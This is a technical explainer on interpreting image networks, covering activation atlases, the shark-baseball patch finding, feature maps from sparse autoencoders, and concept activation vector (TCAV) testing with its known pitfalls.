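Suppose *v* is (1, 1), an equal mixture of two units. An image that produces (3, 0) has a dot product of 3 with *v*, and one that produces (1, 1) has a dot product of 2, so the usual method gives the higher score to the image that excites only one unit. With *n* = 2, each dot product is multiplied by the squared cosine, so the scores become 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 2 × 1 = 2, and the image with the right mixture scores higher. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019), which makes atlases with the same technique, uses the fourth power of the cosine. Carter and colleagues also found that the pictures improved when they rescaled the activation space to even out its stretched directions, although they didn't fully understand why.

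Each cell also has a label, the class that its activations support most. For each of the *m* activations in a cell, Carter and colleagues computed the attribution to every class as activation times gradient, and then took the average:

cell's score for class *c* = (*h*₁ · ∇*S*꜀ + *h*₂ · ∇*S*꜀ + … + *h*ₘ · ∇*S*꜀) / *m*

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₘ are whole activation vectors, and each gradient comes from the photograph that produced the vector. An activation's effect on a logit depends on the rest of its photograph, and averaging smooths out these differences. In early layers the averages are small and the labels are fairly arbitrary, because a texture alone is weak evidence for any class. In mixed5b, the last layer before the logits, the logits depend linearly on the activations, so the gradient of a logit is the same for every photograph.

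### What the maps showed from layer to layer

In the atlas for mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network, animal heads fill the top left. Fur and backs are below them, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, and finally beaches and water. Text and people are on the other side, and fruit, arranged mostly by colour, is towards the left. Some water pictures have labels such as "starfish" and "sea lion" although they show no animals. The pictures of people support classes such as "hammer", "bow tie" and "basketball", since ImageNet has few classes for people. Carter and colleagues suspect that the nearly uniform skin colour in these pictures reflects the training photographs.

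They could also trace paths across the map, from one person to a crowd or from water to beach to rocky cliffs. But they drew these paths on the flat layout and didn't know how the paths run through the layer's full space.

Comparing layers suggests how the network builds up its features. In the regions that support "cabbage", the pictures show nonspecific textures in mixed3b, generic leaves in mixed4c, and leaves curled into balls in mixed5b. Sand and water occupy separate regions in mixed4c, and both strongly support "sandbar". In mixed5b, one picture combines them, and Carter and colleagues say the two ideas appear to be fused into one activation.

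This is plausible, because a position in a later layer takes in more of the photograph and can cover both the beach and the sea. But the picture shows an average, and an average can look fused even if no activation is. Suppose a layer has one unit for sand and one for water:

| Activations in the cell | Average | Activations with both units active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | None |
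| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | All |

Feature visualisation would draw the same wet sand for both cells, although no photograph in the first cell produced a similar activation. The label wouldn't distinguish the cells either. If the gradient for some class is (1, −1), the activations contribute 3 and −3 in the first cell and 1 and −1 in the second, so both average zero and the class seems irrelevant to both cells. To find out whether sand and water merge in mixed5b, you would have to look at the individual activations behind the picture.

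UMAP would usually put vectors as different as (3, 0) and (0, 3) in separate places, so the problem arises mainly when a cell is large or the layout has distorted the neighbourhoods. *TopoAct* (2019) criticises the atlas for this distortion and groups activations in the original space instead. Carter and colleagues had also tried grouping them there, with k-means and other clustering methods, but judged the resulting pictures worse and harder to interpret. A cluster centre is also an average, but the activations it averages are close together in the layer.

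Later work on the same network, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), gives a realistic case. It found that GoogLeNet's curve detectors, each of which prefers a different orientation, all read from one continuous range of activations. As a curve rotates through a full circle, its activation should travel around a closed loop. The average of a short stretch stays close to the loop, but the average of the whole loop lies inside it and doesn't correspond to any orientation.

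### Maps of a single class

A full atlas contains too much for someone interested in one class, so Carter and colleagues first faded out every picture that did not support the class. For "fireboat", the pictures that remained in mixed4d showed windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat".

They then made atlases from only the activations that matter to a class, usually arranging them with t-SNE. The result depends on how the activations are selected. Keeping those that support "snorkel" more than any other class gave ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks. This method can exclude fish, which often appear with snorkellers but may support a fish class more strongly. Selecting activations by the size of their attribution keeps such cues. In Google's announcement of the work, Carter (2019) describes the "red fox" atlas as showing pointed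 ears and white snouts surrounded by red fur, and the woods and snow behind the animal.

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues arranged activations from left to right by the difference between their attributions to the two classes, and used t-SNE to put similar activations at similar heights. Pictures at the far left therefore show activations that count more towards one class, and those at the far right show activations that count more towards the other.

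### The whale and the baseball

When Carter and colleagues compared "grey whale" with "great white shark" in this way, one of the pictures on the shark side looked like a baseball. It also appeared in the mixed5b atlas for "great white shark" alone, among expected things such as water and triangular fins. Its attributions were to many kinds of balls, most strongly to "baseball". They concluded that the network was using the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink inner mouth of a shark.

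If so, a baseball should count as evidence for a shark. They pasted a small picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the answer changed to "baseball".

A detector shared by the shark and baseball classes would explain why a small patch changes the label from whale to shark and a larger one changes it to baseball. In an invented example, the whale photograph has logits of 10 for "grey whale", 8 for "great white shark" and 0 for "baseball". Each unit of patch size adds 3 to the shark logit and 6 to the baseball logit. At size 1 the shark leads with 11, because the photograph already contained a lot of evidence for a large sea animal. At size 3 the baseball leads with 18, against 17 for the shark.

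The clue that led to this experiment came from the atlas's labels, which relate each picture to all 1,000 classes. A heat map of the whale photograph could not have suggested the experiment, because the photograph contained no baseball. CRAFT's crops for "great white shark" probably could not have either, because they would show mouths and teeth. A CRAFT user could in principle get the same clue by computing which other classes a shark concept supports, but would have to think of doing so.

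Carter and colleagues found a similar overlap between "snorkel" and "scuba diver". A round, shiny, metallic picture on the scuba side was most strongly associated with "steam locomotive", and the network seemed to use it to recognise air tanks. In their comparison of "frying pan" and "wok", noodles favoured "wok", presumably because the training photographs show noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. This is a shortcut like the source tag on the horse pictures, whereas the baseball caused an error because it resembled a shark's mouth. In their example, the noodles lowered the score for "frying pan" less than the other patches had lowered the scores for the original classes. Carter and colleagues explain that the noodle pictures were closer to the centre of the comparison, where attribution differs less between the two classes.

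### Ten patches on thousands of photographs

A single altered photograph is weak evidence, so Carter and colleagues tested ten patches, including the baseball and the noodles, on 1,000 ImageNet training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. When the researchers could choose the most effective of four corners and the most effective size for each image, the rate rose to about 1 in 2. OpenAI, whose researchers took part in the work, reports that noodles in the corner fooled the network 45 per cent of the time and that some other patches succeeded up to 93 per cent of the time.

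A patch also hides part of the picture, which might itself change the answer, so Carter and colleagues compared each patch with one of random noise. Noise is a sensible control for what the patch hides, but it doesn't resemble an object. A lemon or a tennis ball would have been a better test of whether the shark answer depends on the stitching or just on a bright round thing in the water. The pasted pictures also don't prove that one detector is responsible. A more direct test would remove the shared direction from the activations and check whether the baseball still changed the answer.

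The experiment shows that people can use an atlas to predict mistakes they didn't know about, and that some of these predictions hold for many photographs, but not how often such predictions are right. Carter and colleagues chose the comparisons and patches themselves and tested only one network. They warn that many class comparisons reveal no such patches and that many pictures in an atlas may have no effect. They also acknowledge that adversarial patches, which earlier researchers had designed to fool networks, work far more reliably.

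### What the sample leaves out

An atlas can show only activations that occur in the sample. Photographs don't normally show a whale next to a baseball, so the atlas contained the two separately and a person had to think of combining them. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations were often enough, but the number needed depends on how common the feature is. A million ImageNet photographs include about 1,000 from each class. If a fifth of the photographs in one class had a source tag, and the tag covered one position in fifty, the atlas would contain about four activations from it (1,000 × 1/5 × 1/50). The grid would average these with nearby activations. Tags and padded strips at the border would be rarer still, since the sampling avoids the edges. SpRAy, which compares heat maps within a class, is much better suited to finding them.

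The map can also change with the choice of method, such as UMAP or t-SNE, and with the method's parameters. Cell size is as arbitrary as bar width in a histogram, and large cells can average away an important feature. Carter and colleagues partly deal with this by redrawing some maps with finer cells as the user zooms in. If a picture of wet sand then splits into sand and water, the user knows it was a blend. But zooming can't separate activations that UMAP has placed on top of each other.

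*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) later adapts the atlas to a single unit, mapping attributions instead of activations to show what excites the unit and what inhibits it. To check the pictures, it feeds each one back into the network and colours the border according to how strongly the unit responds. A user can then see if a picture in an exciting region fails to excite the unit, but the check doesn't show whether real photographs produce the same mixture.

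### Comparing layers and networks

Carter and colleagues had to lay out each layer separately, so similar features appear in unrelated places on different maps. The same happens when the maps come from two slightly different networks, so the team considered atlases inadequate for helping researchers improve a model.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, get around this with a second network. For each unit, they find the images that activate it most and crop them to the relevant part. They pass about 30 crops per unit to Mobile-CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same space, and average the results. Units from any layer or network then have positions in one space, which users can search with words.

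Dreyer and colleagues found a counterpart to the baseball when they compared two versions of ResNet50. One version used the same mop-like concept to recognise both mops and Komondors, dogs whose white coats look like mops. The other version, which had more training, had a separate concept for the dog. They also searched ResNet50v2 for concepts unrelated to oxen that it used to recognise "ox", and found palm trees, carts and Indian people. To test this, they generated images of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees. "Ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them. When a picture contained only one of the three cues, the network's scores were easy to tell from those for real oxen, so someone testing single patches might have been wrongly reassured.

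Their shared map places two units close together if Mobile-CLIP represents their crops similarly, even if the network under study uses them differently. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the stripes on a zebra and on a boarfish, which look alike but may have quite different functions in a network that distinguishes the two animals. The map also has the averaging problem, because a unit that responds to both cats and cars gets a position somewhere between the two. Dreyer and colleagues try to detect such units by splitting each unit's crops into two clusters and measuring how far apart the clusters are.

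### Maps of learned features

In several recent maps, each dot is one direction, or feature, learned by a sparse autoencoder, rather than an average of the activations in a grid cell. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), by the interpretability company Goodfire, uses UMAP to map the features of a large language model and finds clusters for topics such as physics, programming and names. The features came only from internet chat data, so this map also depends on its sample, and Goodfire notes that the features capture only a fraction of the model's computation.

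A learned direction may also fail to match any real activation. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk for DINOv2, a vision network, by requiring each of its 32,000 directions to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. This keeps the directions within the range of what the network produces. But an average of real activations may still not match any of them, as with (1.5, 1.5), the average of (3, 0) and (0, 3).

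UMAP distorts maps of features just as it distorts maps of activations. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found two features of the language model Gemma 2 2B, both about music albums, that were nearest neighbours in the original space but not on the UMAP map. They therefore put a second display next to the map. It covers the features with overlapping balls in the original space, draws a node for each ball, and links two nodes if their balls share a feature. For the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters where the second display showed many smaller ones. The tidy "peninsulas" that Carter and colleagues saw in GoogLeNet's middle layers may be worth checking in the same way. The second display also depends on a setting, though, because the user or the program has to choose the radius of the balls.

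An activation atlas loses information about how units combine, and Carter and colleagues thought this would be hard to fix in two dimensions. A layer can combine a few hundred units in a vast number of ways, and an atlas shows only some of the results, without showing which parts make up each one. A sparse autoencoder recovers parts, but a map of them doesn't show which ones occur together. In DINOv2, the correlation between how often two features are active together and how similar their directions are was only 0.28. When Fel, Wang and colleagues drew lines on their UMAP map between features that are often active together, the lines tangled across the whole map.

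Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) recovers some combinations by returning to the method of the Labrador displays. It maps 10,240 features of SDXL-Turbo, an image generator, and gives each one a small generated picture. It then uses NMF to group the features active in an image. No single feature stood for a whole cat's head, but one NMF group did, and painting with only its strongest feature produced a different creature. The tool lets users paint with such groups on a canvas, much as Carter and colleagues had imagined using an atlas as a palette. Some of the feature pictures are misleading. For example, one feature is active only in the four corners of an image, which a picture of an object can't show.

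*Structuring Sparsity* questions whether a map should use one dot per direction. Its method learns blocks of several directions and describes each activation as a sum of points from a few blocks. In a test on artificial data with known parts, single blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in each part, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, most concepts had two to four dimensions. A single block captured GoogLeNet's curves, which earlier work had divided among separate units and features.

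With blocks, researchers can map the inside of a single concept. Fel, Kowal and Byun (2026), in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, laid a grid over a "pretzel" block in an image generator and produced an image at each point. The resulting pretzels had different twists and braids. In similar grids, the brim angle of hats and the milk pattern in cups of coffee vary smoothly. Each grid covers one concept, so a user would still need another display to find links between classes, such as the one between sharks and baseballs.

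## Cabs, cucumbers and captions: testing a concept chosen by the user

Factorisation, clustering and atlases start from a network's activations, and a person must then work out what the results mean. In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the method of Kim and colleagues, the user starts with a question, such as whether the zebra logit rises when the activations move towards "striped".

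### Why the user chooses

Kim and colleagues presented the method at a 2018 conference, and their slides use a photograph that a network labelled "cash machine". They want to know whether the person in the picture, the person's glasses or the paper affected the label, and whether the same is true of other cash machine pictures. The network has no input feature for any of these, so they define each one with examples. The examples don't have to come from the training data, and the network doesn't need retraining. For some concepts, 30 pictures from an image search were enough.

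Kim gives a practical reason for this choice in a Quanta Magazine interview, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019). Medical experts usually have a list of concepts they care about and don't want to be given someone else's. One doctor who treats diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, already had many hypotheses about a model and could now test them. But the concept has to be something the network's inputs can show. Kim gives "love" as an example of a concept that is difficult for an image network.

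Unlike CRAFT's concepts, a TCAV concept has a name from the start, but the network may not represent it, or may not represent it as a single direction. The user also learns nothing about concepts that nobody thought to test. ACE, which Kim also worked on, addresses this by finding concepts without the user having to propose them.

### From examples to a direction

The user supplies a probe set of positive examples, such as photographs of striped objects, and negative examples, usually random photographs. The network processes them all, and the method records the activations in one layer. If the layer is convolutional, the method flattens all its activations into one vector. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 500 channels would give 98,000 numbers per picture.

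Next, a linear classifier is trained to separate the two sets. Training adjusts the weights *w* and a constant *b* to make *w* · *h* + *b* positive when *h* is the activation vector of a striped picture and negative when *h* comes from a random one. The points where the sum is zero form a flat boundary. The vector *w* is normal (perpendicular) to this boundary and points to the striped side. Scaled to a length of 1, it is the concept activation vector, or CAV.

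*$\alpha$-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler variant that, like ConEx, subtracts the average activation for the negative examples from the average for the positive ones. Suppose a layer has two units, and the averages are (4, 5) for striped pictures and (1, 1) for random ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives a CAV of (0.6, 0.8).

Separating the examples proves little by itself, because with 98,000 numbers per picture and only 60 pictures, a flat boundary can almost always separate them, however they are divided into two sets. Kim and colleagues therefore measured the classifier's accuracy on pictures it had not been trained on. Accuracy was high throughout the network for colours, while for people and objects it increased in layers closer to the output.

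They also used the CAVs to sort other pictures. Among pictures of stripes, the three most similar to a CAV for "CEO" were pinstripes, perhaps because the CEOs in the examples wore suits and ties. Sorting this way can reveal what else a set of examples has in common.

### A score for five zebras

For each photograph of the class, the method computes the gradient of the class's logit *S* with respect to the layer's activations and takes its dot product with the CAV *v*:

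sensitivity = *v* · ∇*S* ≈ (*S*(*h* + *εv*) − *S*(*h*)) / *ε*, for a very small step *ε*

This sensitivity is a directional derivative, the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along the CAV. Its formula resembles the attribution formula in the Labrador displays, but uses the same direction for every image instead of the image's own activations. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity.

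With the CAV (0.6, 0.8) and five zebra images, the calculation looks like this:

| Zebra image | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.12 − 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.3 + 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.06 − 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 5 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 | 0.4 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.8. According to Schnoor and colleagues, a score near 1 indicates a mostly positive influence, one near 0.5 a neutral one, and one near 0 a mostly negative one. But a score of 0 is ambiguous, because a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one.

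The score also ignores the size of each sensitivity, so image 2 counts as much as image 1 although its sensitivity is 25 times smaller. Kim and colleagues say a measure could take size into account, but they chose the sign because it makes the score easy to interpret for a whole class. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) add in *Best of both worlds* that directional derivatives have no known scale, so it is hard to say what counts as a large one.

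The score jumps when an image's sensitivity crosses zero. If the sensitivity of image 4 were 0.02 instead of −0.02, the score would be 1.0. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) gives such borderline images as the likely reason scores often keep varying no matter how many random examples one adds. Schnoor and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing count with a smooth one, Φ(*α* × sensitivity), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *α* sets how steeply the count rises from 0 to 1. With *α* = 10, the five images score 0.82, and the same change to image 4 raises the score only to 0.85.

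The score also depends on the choice of layer. If only linear operations follow that layer, every photograph has the same gradient, so a single CAV can give only a score of 0 or 1.

### Repeating the test

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with a different set of random pictures. They then apply a two-sided t-test to the scores and keep the concept only if the average differs significantly from 0.5. Random CAVs should average 0.5, because swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV and flips the sign of every sensitivity. Schrouff and colleagues, who include Kim, point out that the published code, unlike the paper, compares the scores with those of CAVs trained only on random pictures.

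For the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the test removed a misleadingly high score for dots in layer mixed4a. Among the CAVs that passed, stripes were always the most important concept.

A concept can pass with an average score close to 0.5, because passing shows that the effect is consistent, not that it is large. Suppose the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of their average is then 0.2/√500, or about 0.009, so an average of 0.53 is more than three standard errors above 0.5 and therefore significant. The positive examples also stay the same in every run, so the test can't detect whether the striped pictures share something besides stripes. If they do, the concept's direction can mix stripes with that other feature, which is a serious problem for the method.

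### Comparing related concepts

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar CAVs. To tell them apart, Kim and colleagues use relative CAVs, which take their negative examples from the related concepts instead of at random. A relative CAV for stripes, for example, could use dotted and meshed textures as negative examples.

Here is an invented example. A layer has one unit for any regular pattern and another for stripes. Striped pictures average (4, 3), dotted ones (4, 0) and random ones (0, 0). Subtracting averages gives these CAVs:

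| Striped pictures compared with | Difference | CAV | Sensitivity if the gradient is (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pictures | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| Dotted pictures | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | 0 |

A gradient of (1, 0) belongs to a class that depends on regular patterns but not on stripes in particular. The ordinary CAV makes stripes look important to this class, but the relative CAV doesn't. A concept with a low relative score may still be important, because the score is also low when the concept matters exactly as much as the alternatives.

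### Zebras, fire engines and aprons

Kim and colleagues applied the method to GoogLeNet and Inception v3, mostly with relative CAVs. Some of the results were unsurprising and mainly serve as checks on the method. Red was important for "fire engine", stripes for "zebra" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled".

Other results pointed to biases in the networks. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and arms mattered more to "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. An earlier feature visualisation of a dumbbell had shown an arm holding it, so the score quantified an association researchers had already seen. Kim and colleagues also confirmed an earlier report of a link between "ping-pong ball" and people of a particular race. That effect grew stronger in layers closer to the output, whereas texture affected "zebra" in earlier layers.

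The apron result shows that a small move towards "female" raises the apron logit for most apron photographs. It doesn't measure how often the network fails to recognise an apron on a man, which would matter more to anyone affected by the bias. Measuring that would require photographs of men in aprons. The score gives a good reason to collect them, whereas a heat map that highlighted the wearer would not have shown that gender was involved.

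### An experiment with captions

Nobody knows the correct score for a zebra or an apron, so Kim and colleagues built a dataset in which they could estimate which cue a network used. It contained photographs from three classes (zebras, cabs and cucumbers), each with a caption written on the image. The caption always named the class when there was no noise, while at 30 per cent noise a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the right one in 30 per cent of the pictures.

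The team trained four networks, each with a different amount of noise. A network could learn to use the photograph, the caption or both. To find out which, the team removed the captions and measured each network's accuracy. Accuracy would stay high if the network could recognise the class from the photograph alone, and fall if it needed the caption.

The team then calculated TCAV scores for two concepts per class. They defined the image concept with ordinary pictures of the class. For the caption concept, they kept the word and shuffled all the other pixels, so no recognisable object remained.

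For cabs, accuracy without captions suggested that all four networks used the photograph more than the caption, regardless of noise, and the image concept scored high in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions differed between networks, rising with noise as expected when captions become less reliable, and the score for the image concept rose too. The scores therefore followed the estimated truth both between classes and between networks.

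The ground truth was only approximate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy on pictures without captions doesn't show which cue a network uses when both are present. A network might recognise cabs from the photograph alone and still label a cab "cucumber" when that word is written on the picture. Pictures with conflicting captions would have tested this directly. The experiment was also an easy test because it involved only three classes and two very different cues.

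### Fifty people and their heat maps

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could get the same information from heat maps. They used integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to make maps for the networks trained with 0 and 100 per cent noise, and recruited 50 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

Each participant judged a single network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and type of map. In each task they saw four pictures with their heat maps. They rated from 1 to 10 how important the photograph and the caption each were to the network, then rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

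The maps conveyed the more important cue 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, participants either saw no significant difference between the cues or chose the wrong one. For cabs, those who judged the network trained without noise thought the caption mattered more, although the photograph was estimated to matter more. Whenever one of the two types of map conveyed the right cue, the other did not. Participants were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

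This is good evidence that people can't easily weigh two cues against each other by looking at heat maps. The highlighted pixels on a caption cover a small area, and those on a photograph are spread out, so a viewer has to add them up by eye and then generalise from four pictures. However, the study tested only heat maps, so it can't show that people would understand TCAV scores better. A score for each cue would have answered the question almost directly, but people might have misread it, for example as the share of pictures that contain the concept.

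The researchers had also added the captions themselves, so they knew to test for them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cases where the user doesn't know about the cue. They trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every picture in one age group. When they tested the added cue as a concept, TCAV showed that a network relied on the tag or the stripes, but it detected reliance on the blur less reliably. When they tested only medical concepts, the results for faulty networks did not differ significantly from those for normal ones.

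In these tests, TCAV gave fewer false alarms than heat maps, which often highlighted the tag even when the network didn't use it. But a user must first think to test for a tag, perhaps after seeing clustered heat maps like those that revealed the source tags on the horse pictures. In a related study with 200 people, the only participants who rejected the faulty network were those who saw TCAV scores and had been warned about the cue.

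### Grading an eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause blindness if untreated. Doctors grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) in photographs of the retina. Kim and colleagues tested a network that predicts the grade, and a doctor told them which signs belong to which grade.

For level 4, the scores matched the doctor's judgment, since the relevant signs scored high and a sign that isn't used to diagnose that level scored low. For level 1, microaneurysms correctly scored high, but so did HMA, a sign doctors associate with level 2. The network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the scores could help experts interpret this error. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight for level 1.

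That remedy could make the confusion worse. A high score for level 1 means that moving towards HMA raises the level 1 logit, but the network predicts level 2 only when the level 2 logit is higher. Suppose a step towards HMA raises the level 1 logit by 1 and the level 2 logit by 3. Removing only the effect on level 1 would increase level 2's lead and cause more errors of the same kind. Explaining the confusion requires the sensitivity of the difference between the two logits, which the score for a single level doesn't measure.

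In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) repeated the exercise with public data and a different network. They used 45 positive and 45 negative pictures for each of six signs, with 20 different negative sets, and balanced the other signs between positives and negatives so that a CAV would not capture them by accident. The results again mostly matched the diagnostic criteria. Microaneurysms ranked highest for level 1, and new blood vessel growth, which occurs only at level 4, ranked highest for that level.

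The exception was level 2, where the top concept was IRMA, an abnormality of small vessels that doctors mainly associate with level 3. Storås and Sundgaard checked the data and found that several level 2 pictures did contain IRMA. The network had also graded several level 3 eyes as level 2.

Both studies, however, compare the scores with what doctors do, and agreement with doctors makes an explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful. The network in the second study graded 81 per cent of its test pictures correctly, but its average accuracy across the five levels was only 62 per cent. A network that makes this many mistakes may well differ from doctors in how it grades, and a faithful explanation should then show that difference.

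### Sensitivity, presence and necessity

A score of 0.9 for stripes means that for 90 per cent of the zebra pictures, a very small step along the CAV would raise the zebra logit. People can easily misread it to mean that most zebra pictures contain stripes, or that the network needs stripes to recognise a zebra.

Three invented logits show the difference. Here *s* is the strength of stripes in the layer and *m* is the strength of a mane.

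| Logit | Image | Sensitivity to stripes | Fall in logit if stripes are removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *s* | *s* = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the smaller of *s* and 1 | *s* = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| the larger of *s* and *m* | *s* = 1, *m* = 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the first row, the image has no stripes, yet it counts towards a high score because adding stripes would raise the logit. In the second, stripes account for the whole logit, but the image doesn't count because the logit has levelled off, as in the example from Sundararajan and colleagues. In the third, the image counts, but stripes are hardly necessary because the mane can replace them.

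Schrouff and colleagues propose a measure closer to the last column. It applies integrated gradients along the CAV and averages the results over the class instead of counting signs. If the baseline is the same activation vector with some of the concept removed, the measure is the difference between the network's outputs for the two vectors. This shows how much the concept contributed, subject to the usual doubts about baselines and edited activations.

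They developed it partly because TCAV can give significant scores to concepts that a network doesn't use. Their example is a network that distinguishes vertical bars from horizontal ones. The bars were red or green, but colour was unrelated to the answer, and the network got every test picture right. TCAV still scored colour as significant in two of the three layers. The sensitivities for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but TCAV ignores their size and counts only their signs.

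Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, made the problem worse by correlating colour with orientation, so that 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical ones were green. When they recoloured the bars, the network's predictions stayed the same, so colour had no effect. Yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. If most of the green examples showed vertical bars, the CAV for green would partly be a CAV for "vertical", which may explain the score.

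Goyal and colleagues, again including Kim, propose to measure the effect of a concept by changing it in the image:

causal effect = average output with the concept present − average output with the concept absent

When the concept in an image is changed, everything else has to stay the same. That is easy for coloured bars but difficult for, say, the gender of a doctor in a photograph. For such cases the researchers train a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept, but the generator can learn the same correlations as the network being explained and change other things as well.

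Even the sign of the sensitivity can mislead. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs that were always correctly captioned, so a "cat" caption should count against "dog". But in the fifth layer, the sensitivity of "dog" to the "cat" caption was positive for every test picture. They also object that a score doesn't show whether everyone the network classifies as a doctor wears a lab coat or everyone in a lab coat is classified as a doctor.

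Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues disagree on this last point in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024). They prove that a version of TCAV does measure necessity, which they define as how strongly the concept is present, on average, in the inputs that the network assigns to the class. This version averages the sensitivities instead of counting their signs, and it applies only to the last layer.

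The theorem also assumes that all activation vectors have a length of 1 and that the network assigns an input to the class only if its vector points in almost the same direction as the class's weights. For the two quantities to agree within 0.1, the angle between the vector and the weights can be at most about 3 degrees. All members of the class then have nearly identical activations, so it hardly matters whether one measures the concept in the weights or in the inputs. This is a strong assumption because real classes are usually much more varied.

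Their definition of necessity also measures what occurs together, not what would happen if the concept were removed. On their scale from −1 to 1, green would score 0.8 for the vertical bars of Goyal and colleagues, because 90 per cent of those bars are green and 10 per cent are not. Yet painting them all red would not change the network's answers.

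## Red triangles and skin lesions: when a concept score misleads

A TCAV score can suggest that a network relies on colour when it uses only orientation, as Goyal and colleagues found with their red and green bars. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied how such errors arise and found that a CAV can mix several concepts, that CAVs for the same concept in different layers aren't equivalent, and that a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the picture.

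For their experiments, the researchers wrote a program, Elements, that draws simple pictures of several objects and lets them control each object's colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position. Classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", so a network must detect stripes and a triangular shape in the same object, rather than in separate objects.

### Red objects that are always triangles

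Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the data. In the first, all colours, shapes and textures combine freely. In the second, only triangles can be red, but triangles can be any colour. In the third, all triangles are red, and no other shape is.

They then compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was not positive in the first version and was slightly positive in the second. In the third, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. It can also be negative: CAVs for different colours often had negative similarities, so the CAV for red partly means "not blue" and "not green".

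Colour has nothing to do with the class "striped triangles". In the network trained on the first version, only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers. In the network trained on the second version, red also scored high.

Suppose, for example, that a layer has one unit for red and one for triangles. The red examples average (1, 1), because every red object is also a triangle, and random pictures average (0.2, 0.4). The CAV is the difference, (0.8, 0.6), which already has length 1. If the logit depends only on the triangle unit, its gradient is (0, 1) for every picture. The sensitivity to "red" is then always 0.6 and the TCAV score is 1, even though the logit doesn't depend on colour at all.

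Better examples would solve the problem in this case. Comparing red triangles with triangles of other colours gives a CAV for red alone. But training on the third version doesn't require a network to represent red and triangles separately, and if it uses one unit for both, no choice of examples can separate them.

Did the network trained on the second version really ignore red? Nicolson and colleagues think it probably did, because 2,374 of the 5,000 test pictures contained striped triangles and the network got every one of them right. If triangles of all colours were among them, the network clearly doesn't need red. It could still use red as a substitute for shape. Here are two rules it might have learned:

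| Object | Striped and a triangle | Striped, and either a triangle or red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red striped triangle | Yes | Yes |
| Blue striped triangle | Yes | Yes |
| Blue striped square | No | No |
| Red striped square | No | Yes |

The rules disagree only about red striped squares, which don't exist in the second version of the data. As long as the test pictures don't include any either, a network that follows either rule gets everything right. Under the rule in the last column, the high score for red would be correct. The similarity between the two CAVs could explain the score instead. Perfect accuracy can't show which explanation is right, but testing the network on a few pictures of red striped squares could.

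### Layers that disagree

A TCAV score is computed for one layer, which the user has to choose. In Elements, the concept "cross" appeared to count for the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next. The CAVs for shapes were over 93 per cent accurate in every layer, so poor CAVs don't explain the reversal. In a late layer of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, stripes appeared to support "tiger" and "leopard", while in earlier layers they appeared to make no difference to either.

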